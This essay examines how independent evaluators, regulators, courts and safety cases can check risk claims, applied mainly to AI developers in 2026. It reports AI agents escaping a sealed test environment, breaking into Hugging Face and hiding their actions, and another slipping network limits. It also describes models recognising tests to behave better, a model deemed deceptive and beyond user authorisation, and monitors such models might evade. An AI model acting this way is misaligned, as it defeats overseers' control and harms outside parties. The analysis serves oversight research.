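| Form of review | Who pays | What reviewers can see | Can they publish? | Can they stop the activity? |
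|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal peer review | Mostly nobody, as reviewers are volunteers | The manuscript, seldom the raw data | Usually not | No, only the article |
| Opposed expert teams | Whoever commissions them | What the commissioner shares | If the commissioner agrees | No |
| Accident investigation board | Taxpayers | Wreckage, records and witnesses | Yes | No, it recommends changes |
| Licensing regulator | Taxpayers or the companies it licenses | What the law lets it demand | Yes, except for trade secrets | Yes |
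| Court | Taxpayers and the two sides | What it orders the two sides to produce | Usually | Yes, if it has jurisdiction |

Peer review is the weakest check on a safety claim. In an experiment that Sara Schroter and colleagues reported in 2008, reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* found on average fewer than three of the nine serious errors planted in each paper.

Opposed teams have more reason to look hard for errors, and the Lewis review gained from including both critics and defenders of the reactor study. But opposition alone doesn't produce accuracy. In 1976 the CIA gave its intelligence on Soviet forces to a team of outside critics, known as Team B. They predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had fewer than half that number. The organisers had picked people who already thought the CIA was too relaxed about the Soviet threat, so the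 exercise tested only for underestimates.

Accident boards have the best way of using experts who have a stake in the findings. America's National Transportation Safety Board lets airlines and manufacturers contribute engineers to an investigation, but its own staff write the analysis. The board also doesn't issue licences, so it has no earlier decision of its own to defend. However, this approach requires an accident to study.

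A licensing regulator can act before an accident happens. In 1987 the American nuclear regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. But regulators can come to depend on the companies they oversee, as when American aviation officials let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX.

### Taking the question to court

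A government agency that runs a dangerous experiment may have no outside regulator. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* describes how American law leaves federal agencies to decide whether their own research is safe enough. The government is immune from most lawsuits unless it consents to them. One law gives this consent but allows only compensation after the damage, which would be useless after a global catastrophe, and it exempts agencies' discretionary decisions. Another law lets courts review agencies' actions but doesn't clearly mention experiments, so judges tend not to intervene.

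According to the article, American regulators often act against a private company over a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. Yet the Department of Energy's laboratory started the RHIC collider after one calculation had put the risk to the whole planet at no more than one in ten thousand. That figure was only an upper limit, but no regulator would have accepted it from a company as enough evidence of safety.

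Judges who do hear such cases have to weigh an argument whose calculations they can't redo themselves. The first of two ways Johnson suggests to do this is to examine the people and the structure of the argument. A judge can ask whether the scientists' careers depend on the answer, what their colleagues would think of a dissenter, and how many judgement calls the argument contains. A long chain of assumptions leaves room for bias in a way that simple arithmetic does not.

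This is a sensible way to decide how closely to check an argument, as long as the judge doesn't treat a motive as proof that the argument is wrong. Counting the steps in an argument can also mislead. The case against dangerous black holes is long partly because it adds further defences in case the earlier ones fail, which makes it stronger.

Johnson's second suggestion is to compare what experts say about their own project with what they say elsewhere. For example, the physicist Lisa Randall wrote that the risk of dangerous black holes from the LHC was negligible, but when writing about the financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and that risk assessments are vulnerable to wrong assumptions. A judge could usefully ask her which of those warnings don't apply to physics, and why. Her statements may be consistent, because physicists have tested theories of particles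 far more thoroughly than anyone has tested theories of banking.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies hold the models, training records and staff that a reviewer needs, so nearly everything depends on the access they grant. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators had six days on site in total. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, so it has a stake too.)

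In September Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. OpenAI then published principles for outside evaluation. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these included time for the company to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal when someone finds a security hole that criminals could use, but publishing a finding that a company has underestimated a risk doesn't help attackers.

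Within weeks OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him verbally he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. In a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denied sharing any company secrets.

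OpenAI gave a different account in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described in public. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider decide who is right. Whichever account is true, employees who don't know exactly what they may tell an evaluator are likely to say less.

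Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut ties with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR among four organisations that would work inside the company. The terms below come mainly from the assessors' announcements and from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
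| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and can withhold information |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed in October |
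| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

This falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that no standard for such work exists yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, seems fair in calling the assessors credible and welcoming the programme while insisting that it doesn't meet the pledge.

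Some of Transluce's terms are worth copying. It takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit, because a company can have an accident with a model it has never released.

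Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill can still criticise it. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI that automates AI research in an Anthropic risk report, and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and noted that it is difficult to get calibrated answers to such questions. However, METR could not require Anthropic to change anything.

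### What governments can require

OpenAI links its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September. The accord calls for outside assessment of safety controls, but it is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning. Companies know most about the technology, so the law lets them design their own safeguards, but it requires them to disclose evidence and gives officials a way to check it. This depends on the state having people who can do the checking, and they are scarce. By the time the report was published, one of its authors had moved to Anthropic, another to the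 state office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

Illinois will go further and require audits from 2028. The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It has had little time to show how it will use these powers.

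A court may be the first to check the evidence independently. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case proceeds, OpenAI may have to produce internal records, as the tobacco companies did.

### Publishing evidence instead of verdicts

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies. An auditor needs a precise claim to check, and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. A model may score well on a test of its behaviour only because training taught it to pass such tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers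 would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but wouldn't have to rely on their judgement.

She expects three benefits. Rival companies could copy safeguards that work, even though they can't easily discuss them in private for legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from moving fast, could help set standards. And anyone could tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one, which they can't do from a verdict alone.

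Older cases support the third benefit most strongly. Kent could challenge the RHIC review because it included its calculations, and the Kansas committee could find the 70% because the department had listed its separate estimates. A bare verdict of "low risk" would have hidden the problem both times. Even with published evidence, officials who must approve or refuse a product next month still need somebody's judgement. A company can also influence that evidence by controlling what investigators see.

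Secrecy also limits outside checking, because some details would help rivals and others would help attackers. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked journals to leave out the methods of Fouchier's ferret experiments and a similar study, but in March 2012 it supported publishing revised versions. Even Cotra's colleagues did not release the instructions they gave their AI agents in the Hugging Face investigation.

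A partial solution is to let a reviewer see everything and report on the gaps. For an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by a model, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and judged whether each kind of redaction was justified. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers, states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the text says so. Evidence can also be missing without being redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the Anthropic report it examined had no specific redactions to assess, but relied heavily on tests and surveys that Anthropic had never published.

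### Testing whether a review is independent

1. Who chose the question, the comparison and the endpoint, and did they commit to them before seeing any results?
2. Who picked the reviewers, who paid them, and could an unwelcome finding cost them later work or access?
3. What did the reviewers ask for and not get?
4. Could they speak to staff without the developer choosing whom, and do staff have written rules on what they may say?
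5. Did they recalculate anything from the original data, or only read the developer's account of it?
6. Who can delay or cut the report, and for how long? If there are cuts, have the reviewers said whether these affect their conclusions?
7. Could a specialist reach a different conclusion from the published evidence alone?
8. Has this reviewer ever published a finding that the developer disliked, and did it keep its access afterwards?
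9. If the review finds a serious fault, who has to act on it, and who can stop the work if they don't?

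## Making the case for a technology without a track record

Even reviewers with full access to an AI company need a definite claim to check and a way to tell whether the evidence supports it. Aviation and nuclear power took decades to settle both. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to do the same for advanced AI. Most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and cover narrow-use systems. Some of the AI industry's newer safety practices may undermine established methods.

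### What reactors and aircraft have

Nuclear engineers can calculate from physics how hot a fuel rod will get, but AI developers have no comparable theory. They adjust billions of a model's internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than designing it part by part. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that this leaves developers without a blueprint from which to predict a model's behaviour. A reactor's designers can also show that it would survive a fixed list of severe accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe. Nobody can write a complete list of accidents for an AI system, because people use it for almost anything and it may find ways around its own safety rules.

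Failure records for AI models are short and go out of date quickly. An airliner design may fly for decades, so engineers can use a fault in one aircraft to learn about hundreds of others. By contrast, OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 and had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. A month of safe use of one model is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

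Tests are also less reliable for an AI model than for a pump, because the model can sometimes tell that it is being tested and may then behave better than it does in use. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving. By the rule of three, it should misbehave less than 0.3% of the time. If it recognised 900 of those tests and would have behaved well in them however it behaves in use, only the other 100 count, and the limit rises to 3%. If it recognised all 1,000, the tests give no limit.

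### A safety case for a narrow claim

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. One way to do this is with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. A careful author also lists "defeaters", conditions under which the argument would fail.

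Suppose a developer wants to test a new model for two weeks and claims that the model won't alter any computer outside the test cluster, because three safeguards would all have to fail for that to happen. The figures below are invented.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Chance that it fails | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't try to get out | Its behaviour in earlier tests | 10% | It recognised those tests, or the new tasks are harder and tempt it to cheat |
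| The cluster has no route to the internet | Engineers' inspection, and attacks by other models | 1% | A shared service that nobody listed, or attackers weaker than the new model |
| A monitor raises the alarm and staff stop the test in time | Practice attacks planted by staff | 5% | Real attempts look different, or do their damage before staff respond |

If the safeguards fail independently, the chance of damage outside the cluster is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 20,000. But a model capable of finding a gap that engineers missed may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor misses half of that model's attempts instead of 5%, the chance rises to one in 2,000.

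Response time also matters, because a fast-moving model could do a lot before it is paused. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, its staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity.

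In this example, any one safeguard is enough. Many safety cases instead need every part of the argument to be true, so they get weaker with each added step. To be 99% confident in a conclusion that depends on ten independent statements, the authors would have to be 99.9% confident in each one.

Authors also tend to replace an untestable claim with a similar one that can be tested. For example, they replace "the model won't try to get out" with "the model didn't try to get out in 200 tests". The weakest part of the argument is the inference from the second claim to the first.

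### The Nimrod warning

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft only a year or two earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Because the aircraft had flown for more than 30 years, almost everyone involved assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short and easy to understand, and suggested calling them "risk cases".

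Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT whose work Touzet and colleagues discuss, thinks the task itself is the problem. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and a persuasive argument can stop anyone from looking for other ways it might fail. She would have these people try to show that the system is unsafe instead. A developer could do this cheaply by giving the table above to a separate team and rewarding the team for every defeater it adds.

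OpenAI has accepted the principle of safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

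The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. Some of the advice deals directly with the defeaters in the table. Developers should track how often a model recognises a test, stop if the figure passes a set limit, and keep records that nobody can alter. The software that grades a model's answers shouldn't have access to the model's written reasoning, since training might otherwise teach the model to disguise what it is doing.

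By November, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubts that the guidelines are sufficient but thinks carrying them out fully would be a huge improvement. The Nimrod's safety case suggests a simple way to test whether OpenAI is doing so, by asking how often a safety case has stopped or changed a training run.

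### Putting numbers on a scenario

A safety case covers only the failures that bear on its claim. To compare many possible harms, Touzet and colleagues recommend a risk model, which follows each scenario step by step, as an event tree does for a reactor, and ends with the size of the loss. They quote a simple version by Wisakanto and colleagues:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

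The next table applies the same idea to criminals who use AI to attack company computer systems. Again, the numbers are invented.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that a group gets in | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that it then causes serious damage | 20% | 20% |
| Expected damaging attacks a year | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Expected yearly loss, at $50 million an attack | $10 million | $30 million |

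Developers mostly publish scores for what their models can do. These scores help estimate only one row of this table, the chance that a group gets in. They don't show how many criminals will try or how well companies will defend themselves.

Turning a score into a probability also takes judgement. Malcolm Murray, one of Touzet's co-authors, showed cybersecurity experts a series of increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve. He then asked how likely it was that attackers with such a model would complete a particular step. This is a sensible use of experts, but they get little feedback on such questions, so nobody knows how well calibrated they are.

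Because the model multiplies its estimates together, their errors multiply too. If each of the first three figures for attacks with AI could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the expected number of damaging attacks could be anywhere from 0.075 to 4.8 a year. The model is still useful for working out which measurement would narrow that range most and where a defence would do most good.

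### Lessons from five industries

Touzet and colleagues compared risk modelling in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They found that regulators often require the modelling and international bodies often set standards for it. All five industries also combine probabilities with fixed requirements that a system must meet however unlikely the failure. For example, an airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, and banks must show that they could survive a specified recession.

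The US Navy's submarine safety programme goes furthest in requiring verifiable evidence. It certifies a submarine only on facts such as the measured strength of the hull, and doesn't accept probability estimates because nobody can verify them. Engineers use probabilities mainly for new technology without a track record, such as lithium-ion batteries.

Risk modelling's contribution to these industries' safety is less clear. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had elaborate models, many of which badly underestimated the losses. Cybersecurity is the closest match to AI, because the data are scarce and attackers change their methods in response to defences. It is also where Touzet and colleagues describe some of the most serious problems with modelling.

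They conclude that the probability of the very worst AI outcomes "*must* be zero", and call for research into AI that developers can prove safe. A proof would be valuable, but it couldn't reduce the probability to zero, because the mathematical description behind it could be wrong or incomplete. It is more practical to set some fixed requirements now. For example, a developer can show that a test cluster has no physical connection to the internet without estimating how likely a model is to look for one.

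### Thresholds and certificates

Touzet and colleagues describe a proposal in which AI developers estimate the likelihood and size of each harm, and regulators compare the results with risk thresholds fixed in advance. This works only if the estimates are precise enough. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and the estimate runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1 million, the regulator can't tell whether the risk exceeds the threshold, and needs a rule for what happens until a more precise estimate is available.

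Companies have mostly set thresholds for capability instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" level for those that could open unprecedented ones. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Capability is easier to measure than risk, but the same capability can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) also complained that companies didn't rigorously justify the numbers they chose, and warned that a group of models might cause a catastrophe that no test of a single model would reveal.

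OpenAI's leaders have since proposed thresholds that all developers would share. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want companies to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a threshold. The thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

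Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, suggest a stricter procedure, modelled on aviation:

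1. A public authority fixes an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which the system will operate.
2. Testers take an input, such as a photograph of a road, and make many small random changes to it.
3. For each version, they record how confident the system was in its best wrong answer.
4. They fit a bell curve to these figures and use it to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
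5. They repeat this for many inputs, average the results, and add a margin of error.

Separating the first step from the rest is an improvement because it stops engineers from deciding for themselves how much danger the public should accept. The calculation also doesn't require access to the inside of the system. On small networks where an exact answer was available, the estimates were within 1% of it.

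If that means one percentage point, though, it is ten million times aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours. The formula for the margin of error has a similar limit, since it requires about 1.8 million randomly chosen inputs to bring the average within one in a thousand of the true value at 95% confidence. The bell curve is another weakness. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the figures don't always follow one, and Bailey's study of scientific measurements showed how badly bell curves can underestimate extreme errors.

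Their method suits a narrow system such as automatic braking, their example. It excludes deliberate attacks, and nobody can specify the full range of conditions for a general-purpose model. Certification can also miss a mistake in the requirements. Levy and Perl point out that no airliner crash has been blamed on a failure in software certified under aviation's main standard, but the software in the two 737 MAX crashes worked as Boeing had designed it.

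### Counting only the added risk

Developers and their critics disagree about whether to measure the total risk from a model or only the risk it adds (the marginal risk). In the computer attack example, the total expected loss is $30 million a year, of which AI adds $20 million. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would prioritize risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

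It makes sense to look at added risk, because withholding a model does nothing to stop criminals who can already find the same help in a library. But a model's added risk depends on what else is available. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and criminals need only one. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing because the other would remain, even though together the two companies account for the whole $20 million.

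The comparison can also drift over time. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last, every increase looks minor, but after 20 releases the risk is nearly seven times as high. A company deciding only for itself has reason to consider the risk it adds, but a government can restrict all the companies at once, so it needs to know the total risk, measured against a fixed baseline from before any of the models existed.

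Anthropic's reports try to cover both. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to be candid about the total risk even when a model adds little to it. But he notes that Anthropic can change this policy at any time.

OpenAI's other criteria exclude harms that build up slowly, because such harms are neither instantaneous nor, at first, impossible to remedy. The criteria also exclude dangers that nobody can yet measure, although OpenAI keeps a list of these for further research.

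### A trial with laboratory novices

The added risk that worries governments most is that AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this risk by experiment in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and those who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

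Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole series, compared with five in the other group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded, but even that gap was just short of statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

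The combined estimate is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at such tasks. It doesn't rule out a doubling, and it doesn't show that AI was useless, since the most likely value is above 1.

The result for the whole series is much weaker evidence, because only nine people finished it. It is compatible with anything from a fall of nearly four-fifths in the success rate to an almost threefold rise. If AI had doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had just over a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would have required about 320 people in each group.

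A modest effect on each task may also compound. If a project needs three tasks and AI makes success at each 1.4 times as likely, success at all three becomes about 2.7 times as likely, provided the tasks are independent and success at none of them was already close to certain.

The trial's main limitation is its date. AI companies have released several generations of stronger models since mid-2025, and people have become more practised at using them, but no comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models has appeared. The participants were also novices, whereas Anthropic's June 2026 system card for its Mythos 5 model (a report on the model's abilities and safety tests) said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A trial that takes a summer to run and months to publish will always describe old models, so governments that want current evidence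 would have to pay for a standing programme that repeats the same tasks with each new generation.

### How measurement fared in 2026

Some safety cases rest on a model's inability to do something dangerous, so they need an upper limit on what it can do. METR's best-known measurement is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, the result was about three and a half hours.

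In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops. METR could therefore give only a lower limit on the model's abilities, which doesn't help someone who needs an upper limit.

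Anthropic has published its own risk ratings, but in words rather than probabilities. In February 2026 it rated the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model as "very low but not negligible". In June it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the company's threshold for helping people develop new chemical or biological weapons, although the model might help well-resourced groups. These judgements may be right, but outsiders can't weigh them against the drawbacks of a restriction until Anthropic gives at least a rough range of probabilities.

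The break-in at Hugging Face in July tested a different kind of assurance, containment. OpenAI had placed its agents in an environment that was meant to be sealed, but they got out, attacked a real company and hid some of what they had done. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. As with ordinary software, copies share the same weaknesses, so 1,200 of them don't provide 1,200 independent chances that one will refuse or raise the alarm.

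OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. It also tightened its network controls and held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended. About a month later, another agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training again. OpenAI now says it should not rely on sealed environments alone.

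These incidents show that OpenAI was too confident in its containment in July and that its first round of repairs left at least one gap, though they don't show that AI will cause a catastrophe. Even if an AI model has no track record, its developer's assurances do. Reviewers can list every statement a company has made about what its safeguards would prevent and count how many proved true. That count would be the closest thing available to a test of the company's calibration.

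The record should include successes. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. Sam Altman described the decision as a normal part of business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users. The cancellation is therefore stronger evidence that the tests can detect a problem than that OpenAI would give up a profitable model for safety.

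### Who has to prove what?

People who think the danger is exaggerated put the burden of proof on those who warn of it. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* responds to a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised the possibility that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The article accepts that the possibility deserves investigation, but argues that the claim needs evidence to match and that the severity of an outcome is weak evidence of how likely it is.

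That warning is correct, and Amodei's claim is specific enough that a reader can ask for the tests behind it. But under the C/L rule, a more severe danger justifies action at a lower probability, so evidence can justify caution long before it is extraordinary enough to persuade a sceptic. Suppose a reader starts by giving a danger one chance in 10,000, then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The probability rises to about 1%, which is enough to justify a restriction if the loss would be more than 100 times the restriction's cost.

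The article's own example also supports the opposite view. It praises the physicists who investigated whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They tried to show that it wouldn't, rather than asking Teller to prove that it would, and the test went ahead after they were satisfied.

Others want the extraordinary evidence to come from those who say AI can be made safe. Amodei also made such a claim in a second essay, writing that "with the right choices" developers can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The objection seems fair. If "very small" means one in a million, no theory or operating record for advanced AI comes close to supporting it. Developers should claim only what their evidence can show. For the two-week test above, that might be a risk below one in a few hundred.

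Requiring evidence as good as that for nuclear reactors would stop all work on advanced AI, since nobody can yet produce it. Some people would welcome that, but they should defend it as a ban and account for the lost benefits. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (Karnofsky, 2024) argued for starting with rough safeguards and improving them quickly, because mature methods could take decades to develop. (Karnofsky joined Anthropic soon afterwards.) This approach works for mistakes that people survive and can learn from, as OpenAI did after July, but not for irreversible ones. The evidence required should therefore rise with the damage a model could do if its safeguards failed.

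A third group objects to the numbers themselves. Two long-standing critics of environmental predictions of disaster, writing in the Breakthrough Journal, are sceptical of "p(doom)", the usual name for someone's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. They want analysts to examine the routes to disaster and the assumptions behind the figures. They also think a focus on extinction distorts the debate. As an example, they cite a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which set nuclear war aside as a route to extinction because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, even though such a war could kill hundreds of millions.

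They are right that extinction is the wrong cutoff for most decisions. They are less convincing when they play down recent incidents because they all happened in training or testing, with some of the usual safeguards deliberately switched off. Those conditions are a reason not to infer that commercial products will behave the same way. But nobody had switched off the sealed environment at OpenAI, and Hugging Face was not part of the test.

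A single probability of an AI catastrophe hides the assumptions behind it. Two people who both say 3% may disagree about what AI will be able to do, who will control it and how governments will respond. Anyone who decides to build or restrict the technology relies on some of these assumptions, whether or not they give a figure. Forecasters could instead publish a separate estimate for each route to disaster, with a probability for every step and a list of events that would change the estimate. Critics could then dispute a particular step, and someone could look for a way to test it.
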